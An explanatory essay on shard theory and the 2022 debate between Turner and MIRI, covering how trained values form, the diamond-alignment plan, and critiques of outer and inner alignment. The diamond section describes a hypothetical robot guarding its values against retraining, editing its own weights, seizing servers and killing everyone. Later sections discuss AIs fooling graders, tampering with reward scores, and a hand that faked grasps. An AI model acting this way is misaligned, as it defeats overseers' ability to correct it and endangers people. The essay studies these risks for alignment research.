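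A shard is a set of computations that past rewards built up in this way. It becomes active in contexts resembling those of the earlier rewards and pushes decisions towards the things that led to those rewards. The baby's juice shard would include the grabbing reflex, the turning around, and the added weight given to plans that end in juice. Shards can be more complex. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner had become a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The smile is rewarding, and the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke, grow into a friendship shard.

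### How several shards reach one decision

A baby develops many shards at once, and they can conflict. It might turn towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, without reaching either. Pope and Turner expect learning to remove most of this dithering, because a baby that carries out one plan gets more rewards. They describe the result as bidding, in which an active juice shard makes the planner more likely to choose a plan that leads to juice.

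In the basic theory, a shard only repeats what has worked before, although the word "bidding" can suggest that each shard is a small person with its own plan. If calling up a memory of juice has often led the planner to choose juice, the juice shard will come to call up that memory at useful moments. If this has never happened, the shard is no more likely to call up the memory than to do anything else.

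Pope and Turner give no formula for combining bids. Leon Lang, who wrote a breakdown of the theory's claims, describes one possibility for neural networks: each active shard adds a number to the score of each action, and the network turns the totals into probabilities with the same exponential formula as for the two-weight robot. Suppose the baby has three plans, and both shards are active:

| Plan | Juice shard | Adult shard | Total | Probability |
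|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink the juice alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 21% |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 2 | 2 | 21% |
| Take the juice to the adult | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 58% |

The baby will most likely take the juice to the adult, although neither shard scores that plan highest. Now suppose that the adult steps into the next room, and that only the sight of the adult activates the second shard. The baby still knows where the adult is, but the totals become 2, 0 and 1.5, and the most likely plan is to drink the juice alone, at 57 percent.

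An agent that maximized a single utility function over outcomes would not change its mind this way. If it preferred sharing the juice and knew that it could still easily reach the adult, it would go next door. Udell gives an example from adult life, someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. Most of the time the person's other shards keep them away from alcohol, but the alcohol shard takes over once a drink is in front of them.

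However, Udell sees shards as the form a utility function takes in a brain too limited to hold a ranking of all possible worlds. If shards bargained perfectly, he argues, the person would behave much like someone maximizing a blend of what all the shards favour. How shards might settle their conflicts became central to the dispute with MIRI the following month.

Shard theory also differs from the view that a trained agent is a collection of fixed habits. A habit of grabbing visible juice doesn't help in a new house where the juice is behind a closed door, but a baby with a world model and a planner could work out that it has to open the door. One critic on the forum considered shard theory little more than a new name for the common machine learning assumption that networks are just sets of heuristics. Turner replied that this assumption usually refers to a collection of shallow statistical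 rules, whereas he was interested in how heuristics link up during training until they amount to intelligence.

### What the theory rules out

Shard theory rules out some shards. If it could attribute any behaviour to a shard, it would explain nothing. Since a shard is part of the network, it can respond only to concepts that the network represents, so an agent cannot value something it has no way to recognize. Shards also form only through rewards, so a baby that has never had any reward connected with juice, even indirectly, should not have a juice shard.

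Udell also predicts that simple agents should learn many different stand-ins for reward. In the real world, a single reward follows a mixture of sights, movements and thoughts, and crude credit assignment strengthens many of them. He contrasts this with the predictions that training instills just one stand-in at random and that it always instills a desire for reward itself. He expected researchers to be able to test some of these predictions on existing networks.

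Udell's evidence from human life is less clear. Most people know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuits, and they avoid it anyway. He says this is because their present shards predict what a strong heroin shard would do to everything else they care about. This is a good argument against the idea that people only pursue reward. But it doesn't favour shards over a utility function, because an agent with a fixed utility function also has good reason to avoid a drug that would change its goals.

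Udell's other example supports his argument better. A student turns down a prestigious law school for fear that it would strengthen a selfish streak the student already dislikes. This is harder to explain with a single utility function, because the student is opposing one of their own motives.

Udell thought shard theory would probably fail, because such attempts usually do, but he thought its competitors had little support either.

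### The objection from heredity

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, objected in October 2022 that shard theory treats people as too much of a blank slate. Behaviour geneticists estimate a trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with differences in their genes. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, covering over 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family usually made almost no difference. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40 percent and listed religious, moral and economic values among many others that genes partly influence.

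He also thought shard theory got the timing of genetic influence wrong. If genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience does the rest, genetic influence should fade with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

Pope replied that his rough guess for the heritability of values had been about 50 percent. Genes can shape reward circuits, which can vary from person to person. For example, breeders could hardly have domesticated foxes if all foxes had found the same things rewarding. On this account, a child who finds company slightly more rewarding than other children do might develop quite different shards over twenty years.

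Pope also replied that inborn rewards could gain influence over a person's lifetime, just as an artificial agent's behaviour starts out random and increasingly reflects its built-in reward function during training. Turner added that the reward circuits themselves could change with age.

These replies deal with the heritability figures fairly well, but they also show that the figures are a weak test of shard theory. Pope thought the theory probably ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. A heritability of 30 or 60 percent would fit the theory equally well. The essay *Heritability* likewise warns against expecting genetic studies to lead directly to a clear account of how a trait comes about.

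Miller's other argument concerns the mechanism. Turner had written that the genome could not scan a brain to find the concept of death. Miller answered that genomes build spines and retinas without scanning them, because evolution keeps the variants that work. Pope replied that the claim was narrower, namely that an inborn circuit has trouble connecting to one particular concept in a model the brain has learned. This limits how genes can influence values but does not prevent them from doing so.

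Byrnes had described one way around that limit. The genes could specify what a circuit has to predict, such as a certain taste, and the circuit could learn which thoughts predict it. A learned idea could then trigger an inborn response without the genes having to locate that idea. He distinguishes the inborn grimace of disgust from the learned concept of disgust and from the learned set of situations that trigger the grimace, such as hearing someone say they are about to lick their armpit. If he is right, genes can influence how people respond to quite abstract ideas, but only with the help of learning.

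Pope also argued that the human genome is too small to describe an adult brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to roughly 750 megabytes. A commenter pointed out that a short program can produce far more data than its own length. The genome's size therefore limits how much independent detail the genes can supply, but it doesn't show that most of the wiring is random at birth. Turner thought the account of how shards form didn't require a mostly random cortex, but if that assumption turned out to be false, he would trust the account less and look for other sources of people's values.

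### Words and second thoughts

One critic, who agreed with much of shard theory, argued that people acquire most of their values through language. A child can learn that theft is wrong, for example, without ever stealing anything. In this view, large groups have developed ideas about right and wrong over a long history because they need shared rules to hold together. Children absorb these ideas largely by learning to predict what people say, and inborn drives only anchor them. The critic received a request for examples but no real defence of the theory.

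Pope and Turner's assumptions leave some room for this view, since they include predictive learning and another person's smile can be a reward. A child could learn from conversation what people mean by "theft" and come to care about it through rewards for pleasing its parents. But predicting that adults will condemn theft is different from being against it, and the disagreement is about how much coming to be against it depends on rewards. If people can acquire a value from words without any reward, the juice story describes only part of how values form.

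ErisApprentice (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* after comparing the theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a signal or an action with a reward. But the theory does not address top-down influences, in which broader brain processes can affect what a person learns from an event.

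Udell had already found a similar problem. As people get older, they get better at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. Yet the inborn circuits that assign credit have no access to this better understanding. Udell suggested that shards might influence which memories the brain keeps learning from, and so strengthen themselves or weaken competing shards. He considered this explanation incomplete and said that such puzzles might well falsify the theory.

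### The gap between reflexes and planners

Other readers thought shard theory didn't explain the middle of the process. The process starts with reflexes like the baby's and, in Udell's version, ends with intelligent shards that have beliefs and bargain with one another. One commenter pointed out that alignment researchers had always expected AI to begin as a crude collection of heuristics and end as a rational agent, without knowing what would happen in between. The commenter thought shard theory left the same question open about the shards within a mind.

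Turner replied by pointing to the passages about the crude planner and the juice behind the baby. These explain why a baby would start to use predictions, but they don't explain how a shard could come to have goals and strategies of its own. Turner agreed there was a substantial gap. He said he had some unpublished models and was writing pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect. He later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because so many people told him they already knew it, and that he had turned to experiments instead.

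Shard theory also lacked a precise definition of a shard. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who published a detailed appraisal in December 2022, noted that nobody had a procedure for finding shards in a network. Without such a procedure, it is hard to tell an agent with a juice shard and an adult shard from an agent with a single, more complicated preference for both.

### Claims that stand or fall separately

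Chan divided the theory into nine theses, and a reader can accept some without the others. One is that shard theory describes people well. Chan pointed out that the theory could be wrong about people and still be right about AI, because artificial networks start out blanker than babies do. Miller's evidence would then not directly count against its claims about AI, but the theory would lose much of its credibility, since people were the inspiration for it.

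Lang separated the claims that involve shards from those that don't, and agreed with two that don't require a brain or a network to contain distinct shards. He fully agreed that an agent's behaviour depends on the whole training process, including the order of its experiences and how it explores, and not just on the reward function. He tentatively agreed that people learn most of their complex values during their lifetimes.

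The claims about shards build on one another, so someone could accept the first and reject the rest. Lang accepted, again tentatively, that rewards leave behind sets of computations that become active in particular contexts. He was unsure whether these sets are inactive most of the time and work largely independently, as assumed in the table of bids above, and whether they use a shared world model to agree on plans. He thought the last claim, that shards eventually work out a single utility function together, went far beyond the evidence.

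Chan similarly distinguished the claim that an agent's final values depend heavily on its early experience from the claim that engineers can use this to give an agent the values they choose. He granted that the first is true to some degree. The second doesn't follow from it, because the process might be too sensitive to small accidents for engineers to control.

As a warning, Chan described small networks that learn to add numbers the way hours add up on a clock, by combining waves of a few frequencies. He trained four networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. Three came to rely mainly on four frequencies and one on three, while an earlier network of the same kind had used five. Arithmetic is very different from values, but the result shows that the same training can produce different internal workings. Turner and Pope's hopes for alignment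 depend on the claim about control, and the juice story supports it only weakly, because it is an after-the-fact explanation of how a baby came to value juice.

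## October 2022: a plan for an AI that values diamonds, and MIRI's reply

In early October 2022, Turner tried to describe in advance how engineers could give an AI a value of their choice, after someone told him that his criticisms of outer and inner alignment were much more specific than his alternatives. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells the story of a robot that learns to value diamonds, becomes smarter than people, and still values diamonds. Soares replied on October 13 that he doubted the plan would work.

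### Diamonds as a test problem

MIRI had posed the problem of designing a diamond maximizer, a hypothetical AI that reliably makes as much diamond as it can. Diamonds are easier to describe than human values, since a diamond is a lattice in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. According to Soares, a solution may assume a simplified world and even impossible amounts of computing power. MIRI thought that anyone who solved it would learn something important about how to give a mind a chosen goal in general.

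Even the goal of maximizing diamonds is complicated to specify. A reader of Soares's reply drafted a specification and had to decide how much carbon-14 a diamond may contain, how to treat atoms near the surface or a flaw in the crystal, and how to subtract the diamonds that would have existed without the AI. The reader expected the draft to contain mistakes.

Turner aimed for something weaker, an AI that makes a great many diamonds and may also pursue other things. He thought getting an AI to settle on maximizing a single quantity like this was "extremely hard and anti-natural". The equivalent for human values would be an AI that really helps people, among other goals, without perfectly maximizing those values. Turner allows the AI to kill everyone because the story is only meant to test whether engineers can instil a chosen value. He made up many of the details to keep the story concrete,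 and he thought AGI would more likely come from language models than from reinforcement learning.

### From pretraining to a diamond shard

The robot's network is first pretrained on several kinds of data, such as images and text. It then learns to imitate the recorded actions of people in simulated environments before it controls a real body. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some recordings show people walking to diamonds because they want them. The network should therefore have a concept of diamond before it gets any rewards. Turner relies here on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different minds learning about the same world arrive at many of the same concepts.

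The engineers now reward the robot for approaching a diamond it can see. They also show it other objects and penalize it for approaching those. Turner's list of scenes rules out several simple rules that the robot might otherwise learn:

| What the robot sees | Reward for approaching | Rule that this discourages |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | |
| A sapphire | Negative | Approach gems |
| A white, shiny object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Approach shiny things |
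| A small object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Approach small things |
| Five chairs | Negative | Approach any object |

Since the network already represents diamonds, Turner expects the updates to create a rule like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", which would be the beginning of a diamond shard. Engineers could also use interpretability methods, which try to identify what a network represents, to find which features respond to a diamond. They could then add scenes until only the diamond feature predicts the reward.

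The scenes exclude only stand-ins that someone has thought of or found in the network. For example, a robot that approaches anything cut like a diamond could pass every test in the table unless the white, shiny object was a good glass copy. The engineers would need to include such copies and be able to tell them from real diamonds.

Turner wants this training to happen early, while the robot knows nothing about its training and cannot plan far ahead. In item 17, Yudkowsky worries that an AI could plan to mislead its makers. A robot at this early stage cannot do that, so its behavior shows its real inclinations, and the updates act on those.

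The robot does not need an exact definition of a diamond. Its diamond shard pushes it harder toward things that activate its diamond concept more strongly, so it heads for typical diamonds. Turner notes that some people also come to care about diamonds without a precise definition.

### Harder tasks, same diamonds

The robot then trains on harder tasks, from simulated chess to mazes in the real world. Each task ends at a diamond, where the robot gets its reward. The robot keeps its memory from one task to the next. Each task strengthens the computations useful for that task, but every task also strengthens the diamond shard.

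However, every task could also strengthen thoughts about reward, as Turner had conceded in the debate about his July essay. He still expects the robot to develop only a weak reward shard, because it would come to value diamonds before it understood its training well enough to think about reward.

To make the robot want more diamonds and not just some, the engineers offer it gambles. It can have two diamonds for certain and a negative reward, or a 50 percent chance of five diamonds and a positive reward. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the rewards train the robot to prefer the larger expected number. Turner admits that this might also strengthen its interest in reward.

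As the robot learns more about the world, it might replace its concept of diamond with something that people would not recognize. Turner argues that the existing concept has "job security" because the diamond shard already earns the rewards, so updates keep strengthening it. One reader wasn't sure this would be enough, and suspected that the drift towards stranger concepts might stop only once the robot wanted to stop it.

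Another reader questioned whether early learning has such a lasting influence. In a very large network, each update changes the weights only slightly, and training might strengthen every rule that fits the data instead of building mainly on the first one learned. If so, the diamond shard's head start would matter less. The reader also thought it too good to be true that gradient descent would depart from ideal learning in exactly the way alignment needs. Turner replied that this convenience was no reason to expect failure, and that effective learning algorithms might well have such properties, as they seem to in some people.

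Turner cites image classifiers as evidence that engineers could study these early stages in smaller systems. Networks of different designs learned to classify the same pictures in a similar order, and the stronger networks then went on to learn more. This is mildly encouraging, but the evidence is limited to image classification, and Chan's arithmetic networks are a reason for caution.

### Guarding a value against change

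The robot keeps predicting what it will see next, which requires it to learn about itself. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If this person plans to walk past the bag and leave the house, they will wrongly predict that they won't eat any unless they account for the bag's effect on them. In the same way, the robot learns to predict which shards will be active later, and eventually how further updates will change them.

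By this point the robot also has a power-seeking shard, because keeping its options open helped with many tasks. If more training would strengthen this shard at the expense of the diamond shard, the robot predicts that it would then make fewer diamonds. Since it still bases its decisions mainly on diamonds, it rejects the plan to train further. Turner infers that the robot will protect its present values from further training.

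The robot could do this by restoring an earlier copy of itself when its values drift, limiting how strongly other shards can activate, or setting an update's step size to zero. It could also test changes on a copy of itself first. Turner thinks it would be in a better position than human engineers, because it can read and edit its own weights and its successors would be modified versions of itself. In his story, the robot eventually takes over the world's server farms, kills everyone, and continues to improve itself in safety.

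The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the robot already bases its decisions mainly on diamonds. By the same reasoning, a robot that mainly valued shiny stones would protect that value and resist engineers who discovered the mistake and tried to correct it. The engineers therefore have to get the value right before the robot starts protecting it, and until then nothing in the robot keeps the value from drifting.

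The diamond shard must also be active when the robot thinks about its training, even when no diamond is in sight. If only the sight of a diamond activated it, as only the sight of the adult activated the baby's second shard, it would not influence a decision about step sizes. Turner hopes that the varied tasks will make the shard active in most situations.

Finally, the robot has to understand itself correctly. Turner asks what happens to a desire to be near diamonds when a robot discovers that it runs on servers in many places. He lists this among his open questions, along with whether the diamond concept and the diamond shard form, and whether shard theory describes AI at all.

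### The values handshake

The robot still has several shards, which can conflict. Suppose it could acquire 100 distant diamonds, but only if it leaves at once, and seeing some nearby diamonds activates a desire to look at them. If it fetches the distant diamonds first, it can look at the nearby ones later. This is a Pareto improvement over staying to look, meaning that it serves at least one of the robot's values better and none worse.

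Turner expects the robot to rewrite itself to remove such waste. He calls the result a values handshake, a settlement that merges the shards active at the time into a single utility function for every situation. The diamond shard has the most influence because training strengthened it the most, so the robot makes a great many diamonds. The function also gives some weight to games, power and a few other things. Turner accepts that many agents made of shards would end up maximizing some utility function, but he sees that function as something the agent works out to serve values it already has.

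A Pareto improvement doesn't determine how the shards divide what they cannot share. If diamonds and games both use the same 100 units of energy, no split is better for both shards than another, whether it is 100 to 0, 50 to 50 or 0 to 100. Turner expects trade to soften such conflicts, for example in a future where some comets are better for making diamonds and others for making staples. Suppose one comet can become 10 tonnes of diamonds or 2 tonnes of staples, and another 2 tonnes of diamonds or 10 tonnes of staples. Splitting each comet in half gives 6 tonnes of each product, but using each comet for what it does best gives 10. Trade makes more available to both shards but doesn't determine how much influence each should have.

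### Soares's objections

Soares presented his reply as an extension of his earlier argument that people's kindness depends on particular features of how they evolved, so we should not expect it in an AI that develops differently. He thought the same applied to the other shards that Turner and Pope hoped to create. Turner preferred to call kindness contingent rather than unnatural. If shard theory is right about people, their values are a predictable result of how they learn, and engineers might reproduce the conditions that produce those values. The two descriptions are compatible, since a value can depend on special conditions and still appear reliably when those conditions hold.

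Soares then argued that the plan would not produce general intelligence. If training were always about diamonds, the robot would become a simple machine that steers towards them. If the engineers added tasks that require thinking, the rewards would also give the robot other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his tasks did require thinking and that he didn't mind if the robot also valued understanding.

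Turner also suggested how the robot could surpass the people it had imitated. Experts are often good at noticing what matters for a judgment but bad at weighing it, so simple statistical formulas that use the same information can outperform them. Reinforcement learning might similarly find better ways to combine the skills the robot had copied from people. He admitted that he had not tried to make the training efficient. His answer shows that the tasks could require intelligence, but not that the robot would still care mainly about diamonds as it became more intelligent.

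Soares expected that even if the robot formed some goal related to diamonds, it would also acquire goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain ways, and being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but he asked why the robot wouldn't have a diamond goal as well. His own list of the robot's final values includes both seeing diamonds and being near them.

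Whether extra goals are harmless depends on how they combine. Suppose a fixed amount of material can become one diamond or two pieces of glittering glass per unit, and the robot gives diamonds a weight of 0.6 and glass a weight of 0.4. If it simply adds up

0.6 × diamonds + 0.4 × glass

then a unit of material is worth 0.6 as diamond and 0.8 as glass, and the robot will make only glass. If the value of each product instead grows with the logarithm of its quantity, so that each further piece matters less, the best plan uses 60 percent of the material for diamonds.

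Soares predicted something like the first result. He thought that even if the robot had a diamond shard, the outcome that best satisfied its mixed goals would probably be a universe full of something other than diamond. Turner asked why a strong diamond shard wouldn't oppose any compromise that led to no diamonds. This is a good reply if the robot resolves conflicts between its goals by something like bargaining and can foresee the result. But if it maximizes a weighted sum of its goals, it may make no diamonds even if they have a large weight.

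### Which values survive reflection?

Soares's most serious objection is that a demand for consistency doesn't determine how the robot will resolve its conflicts. Many people could drop a nuclear bomb but couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by deciding to care about people even when they are out of sight, or just as easily by deciding to care no more about people in front of them than about people in the abstract.

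A value that is strong in daily life can also be overridden on reflection. Soares imagines someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it, and who might side with the unease after reflecting. Similarly, the diamond shard controls most of the robot's behaviour, but that doesn't guarantee it will control the settlement. Soares complained that Turner's account of reflection showed only that the robot would become aware of its shards.

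Turner replied that Soares had overlooked the argument about guarding values, which is that a robot that bases its choices on diamonds will reject a settlement that leads to fewer of them. He also thought that the pleasure of mocking others was a special case, because it directly opposes values such as empathy, and those values can lead a person to give it up. A desire to make diamonds competes with a desire to make staples only for material and energy, so the robot can compromise between them.

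This distinction helps, but it doesn't cover the robot's power-seeking shard, which might favour whatever settlement gives the robot the most power. Another commenter expected values closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power, to have an advantage because planning carries out the reflection. Other shards would then resemble the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which people work around without thinking that eating ice cream is deeply important. Turner conceded that the objection remained a real worry and that the subject needed much more thought, perhaps a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

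One commenter proposed treating reflection as another training task. Engineers could put the robot in situations where it examines its values and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But a robot able to examine itself may also understand why it is getting these rewards, and it could then give the right answer for reasons other than wanting diamonds. Turner tried to avoid this problem by creating the diamond shard early.

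A pseudonymous commenter, lc, challenged Soares by arguing that people have become smarter and more powerful, and have picked up interests such as curiosity, but most still have children. Another commenter replied that education and income go along with having fewer children, and that people often choose other things they value, such as sex with contraception or pets. Birth rates below replacement lead towards no descendants over many generations. At 1.4 children per woman, with about 2.1 needed to replace the population, each generation would be two thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations fewer than 2 percent would remain.

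lc answered that averages hide differences. Some people want large families despite contraception and opportunities for education, and they would continue to have children. lc also thought that MIRI claimed something much stronger, namely a chance of more than 99 percent that even an AI trained specifically to care about humans would not care about them at all. The other commenter had not meant to defend that figure, only a substantial chance that people would eventually stop having human children.

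Fertility is an imperfect comparison, since contraception and higher incomes change people's options as well as how they reflect on their values. But it shows that a desire can weaken in many people without disappearing from all of them. This is a reason not to be nearly certain that a trained value will vanish, though it doesn't show that a single AI's diamond shard would survive.

### What would success teach?

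Soares also denied that the plan's success would give MIRI what it had wanted from the problem. He summarized the plan as training a robot around diamonds and hoping that some concern for diamonds survives. Even if it did, he thought, the engineers would not have learned how to aim a mind reliably. He did not expect the first powerful AIs to be neatly organized around one objective. He later clarified that he expected them to start as a tangled mess and become more orderly over time in ways people could not predict, and that he wanted to know how to direct that process.

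Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve MIRI's problem and that MIRI had chosen the wrong one. In his view, imagining unlimited computing power leads people to think about a machine that examines every possible plan and picks the highest-scoring one, a design he considered basically impossible to align. He compared his plan to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain what the network will learn internally. He also thought a plausible way to point an AI at particular things in the world, the problem in Yudkowsky's item 19, would be progress.

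Turner and MIRI were partly asking for different things. An engineer can build something that works without a general theory, as the history of deep learning shows. People can test a vision program on new pictures and fix it when it fails, but Turner's robot becomes able to resist correction, so it is riskier to build it with a method that people understand only through trial and error. Turner replied to this kind of worry that the important steps happen early, when engineers can still look inside the network and try again.

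### Errors in the labels

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher known for his work on natural abstractions, objected to an earlier stage of the plan. He argued that human judges make mistakes when they decide what to reward. As with the smudged camera, a rule that also predicts those mistakes will earn more reward than a rule about diamonds, so the robot would learn to pursue whatever the judges reward.

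Turner thought that occasional mistakes would do little harm. If an engineer rewards the robot by accident, the reward may slightly strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near a wall. He imagined the engineers making only 50 to 1,000 judgments, all before the robot had any concept of the people judging it.

Wentworth replied that the robot would not need to understand the whole process. People make systematic errors, and the robot would only need to pick up a simple pattern in them. He mentioned an experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained with human feedback, learned to hold its gripper between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. He also doubted that the intended rule was as simple as Turner suggested. The network may have a concept of diamond, but it has to build the more complicated idea of approaching or producing diamonds from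 several concepts.

The damage from such errors depends on how shards gain strength. Suppose that in 200 trials a diamond rule predicts the reward 190 times, while a rule that includes the judges' errors predicts it every time. The second rule becomes about 5 percent stronger than the first if each correct prediction adds the same amount of strength, but about 58 times as strong if each one multiplies strength by 1.5. Wentworth described multiplicative growth, though he later said his argument didn't depend on it. He thought long training on varied data, or competition in which only the strongest shard determines the action, could have the same effect.

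Turner was unsure how shards grow. He admitted that if small advantages compounded, a few shards would come to control most decisions, and the plan might fail even with perfect labels. Neither man had measurements from a comparable robot, so their disagreement about labels came from their different views of how training works.

Wentworth also doubted that rewards for approaching diamonds would make the robot want to produce them. It might just want to be near many diamonds and never think of making more. Turner said that engineers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he expected the robot to want to make diamonds even without that. He pointed out that he liked the idea of surrounding a star with solar collectors, though nobody had ever rewarded him for building them.

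### Would a few good values be enough?

If Turner is right about the handshake, an AI can be safe for people even if it also cares about other things. He argued that the more interests a negotiation includes, the more likely some of them are good for humans. He guessed that each shard would influence the settlement roughly in proportion to its strength, as long as the agent endorsed it at all on reflection, though a faint dislike of spiders might count for nothing. He also said he would prefer a guaranteed 10 percent of the reachable universe to a 20 percent chance of all of it, although the gamble yields twice as much on average.

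People might need much less than 10 percent. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that gave even slight weight to the survival of the people now alive could spare them while giving up very little. In this respect partial success is easier with people than with diamonds. But the AI would need the right kind of concern for people. In Turner's story, the robot has a weak shard for human approval, and it still kills everyone. This doesn't refute Turner, because nobody in the story tries to strengthen that shard, but it shows that a weak value with some connection to people is not enough.

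Turner also argued that human values don't have to match perfectly, since a person who likes coffee and one who dislikes it don't have to be enemies forever. Wentworth answered that liking coffee is a preference about what one drinks, not about what the whole world should look like, so it gives people little reason to fight. He also cited Yudkowsky's argument that human values cannot safely lose even one component. For example, a future shaped by people's other values but without any boredom might repeat a single pleasant experience forever.

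Turner had suggested that an agent with thousands of small shards could lose one without disaster. The boredom example shows that losing even one could be disastrous if it protects something that no other shard does. Soares agreed that an AI that made a decent amount of diamond and spent many resources elsewhere would be more progress than one that made a little. He doubted that the plan would achieve even that, because he was not confident that a shard would keep its meaning through reflection. A concern for people might likewise turn into a concern for something that resembles them.

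### The choices left open

In January 2023, Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argued that shard theory's plans for alignment required "magic", his term for steps that people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do. The diamond plan has many such steps, including choosing how many diamonds to put in the data, which objects to use as decoys, when to introduce the gambles, and how quickly to make the tasks harder. Turner gives reasons for the general approach but no way to tell in advance whether a particular set of choices will work.

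Steiner granted that value formation might be so robust that most choices would work, but he asked how anyone could find that out before relying on it. He suggested experiments in moderately complex settings, such as Atari games and simulated robots, to see how different sequences of tasks affect what agents do in new situations and whether researchers can predict the results. Turner replied that he had already raised many of these questions himself and had proposed similar experiments the previous July.

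## December 2022: the case against solving outer and inner alignment

The engineers in Turner's diamond story never find a reward that measures diamonds perfectly, and they don't want the robot to pursue its reward. Turner explained why in December 2022 in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which criticizes a three-step strategy he derived from Christiano's description of the two terms. In this strategy, designers find an objective that captures what they want almost perfectly, use it as the loss function in training, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner considered all three steps unnecessary. He also thought that finding such an objective would be harder than solving alignment as a whole, and that getting an AI to care only about it might be too.

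### Diamonds and estimates of diamonds

The objective would have to provide what Turner calls robust grading, an evaluation that stays correct even when a very capable system searches for inputs that score highly. This is appealing because a robot that makes diamonds, for example, has to consider several plans and choose one, so it seems to need a way to grade them. Designers would look for a good grader (outer alignment) and train the robot to choose the plan with the highest grade (inner alignment).

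Suppose the grader is a simulation of a very smart person who reads each plan and estimates how many diamonds it will produce. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the robot looks for the plan with the highest estimate. Turner objects that this robot doesn't care about diamonds. If one plan contained a misleading argument that made the simulated person expect a trillion diamonds, the robot would prefer it to a plan that would really produce a million. The robot would make diamonds only if it couldn't think of another way to get a high estimate. Turner compares this to creating a superintelligent sociopath who only wants to make toasters, and arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

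People also evaluate plans, but Turner thinks the evaluation plays a different role. Someone who wants a fun evening might imagine a concert and a dinner and choose whichever feels better. They are looking for fun, and finding a plan that feels good is a side effect. They wouldn't want a trick that made a dull evening seem like a wonderful plan.

Turner was 95 percent confident that any such grader would give some high scores for reasons unrelated to what its designers meant to measure. He reasoned that there are exponentially many possible plans, that the AI searching through them would be superintelligent, and that questions about the real world rarely have precise answers that a program can check. The designers would have to protect the grader from an AI they had trained to look for its mistakes. Turner considered this a basic design error, like installing a small refrigerator in a toaster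 to counteract the heating element.

He also considered letting the grader become smarter along with the AI. At every stage, the grader would still have to correctly judge every plan the AI was smart enough to consider, and he saw no way to guarantee that.

The danger grows with the number of plans the AI considers. Suppose one plan in a million fools the grader. A person who considers three plans has a 0.0003 percent chance of finding one, while a machine that considers ten million is almost certain to find one and will choose it for its high grade. Turner wrote that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them. He also expected a reflective agent that values diamonds to avoid ideas that might fool its own judgment, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds.

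A commenter replied that people fool themselves fairly often, for example by founding cults or inventing crazy ideologies. If a million people each consider three plans, the same odds give a 95 percent chance that at least one person finds a plan of the dangerous kind. The commenter argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search as much as a society does. Turner agreed that people are vulnerable to such ideas and raised his estimate of how common the ideas are. Another commenter noted that the AI itself would decide which ideas were misleading, so it might consider a plan clever that its programmers would call a trick.

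One critic thought Turner was comparing the two designs unfairly. An AI that wants high grades may trick its grader, but an AI that pursues learned values may have learned the wrong ones, and Turner had emphasized only the first danger. Turner answered by supposing that each design succeeds. An AI that wants high grades may still not produce diamonds, even if its grader cares about diamonds, while an AI that cares about diamonds itself will make them. He is right about this ideal case, but engineers also need to know which kind of AI they are more likely to get, and they can't learn that from this comparison.

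Turner found some evidence in researchers' failure to specify objectives that a powerful AI could safely maximize. They had tried and failed to do this for human values, then for diamonds, and even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, the strawberry objective should have been much easier to specify, so Turner suspected that the difficulty came from robust grading itself. He also argued that these failures are little evidence of whether engineers can shape an AI's values through training. This is fair, but for the same reason the failures don't show that shaping values is any easier.

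### Raising the score by tampering

In an appendix, Turner argues that no physical score is safe to maximize. A score has to exist somewhere in the world, for example as a number in a computer's memory. Even if the number is always high when the AI does what its designers want, an AI that gains access to the memory can set it even higher.

Designers could penalize tampering. But once the AI has replaced the scoring procedure, the penalties stop, and the benefits can continue for as long as the AI controls the score. To see the effect, suppose that the diamond robot earns 0.5 per step for honest work. Tampering takes 1,000 steps, each with a penalty of 100, and then lets the robot give itself a score of 1 per step for a million steps. The totals are:

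tampering: 1,000 × (−100) + 1,000,000 × 1 = 900,000

honest work: 1,001,000 × 0.5 = 500,500

A penalty of 1,000 per step would reduce the total for tampering to 0 and make honest work the better choice. But if the robot could look ahead ten million steps, tampering would again have the higher total, 9 million against about 5 million for honest work. A long enough period would make up for any fixed penalty.

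This changes if the robot cares much less about the distant future. With the original penalty and no limit on the number of steps, tampering is worth the penalty only if each step counts for at least about 99.9995 percent as much as the one before. Turner therefore limits his argument to agents that hardly discount the future, or that care about their average score or their score at some late date.

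The calculation also assumes that the robot already wants a high score. A robot that wanted diamonds would count diamonds instead, and it would make none while reprogramming the scorer. In his July essay, Turner discussed whether training tends to produce robots that want a high score, and he thought it did not. The calculation is therefore an argument against trying to build a robot that pursues its score, not a prediction that a trained robot will tamper with the scorer.

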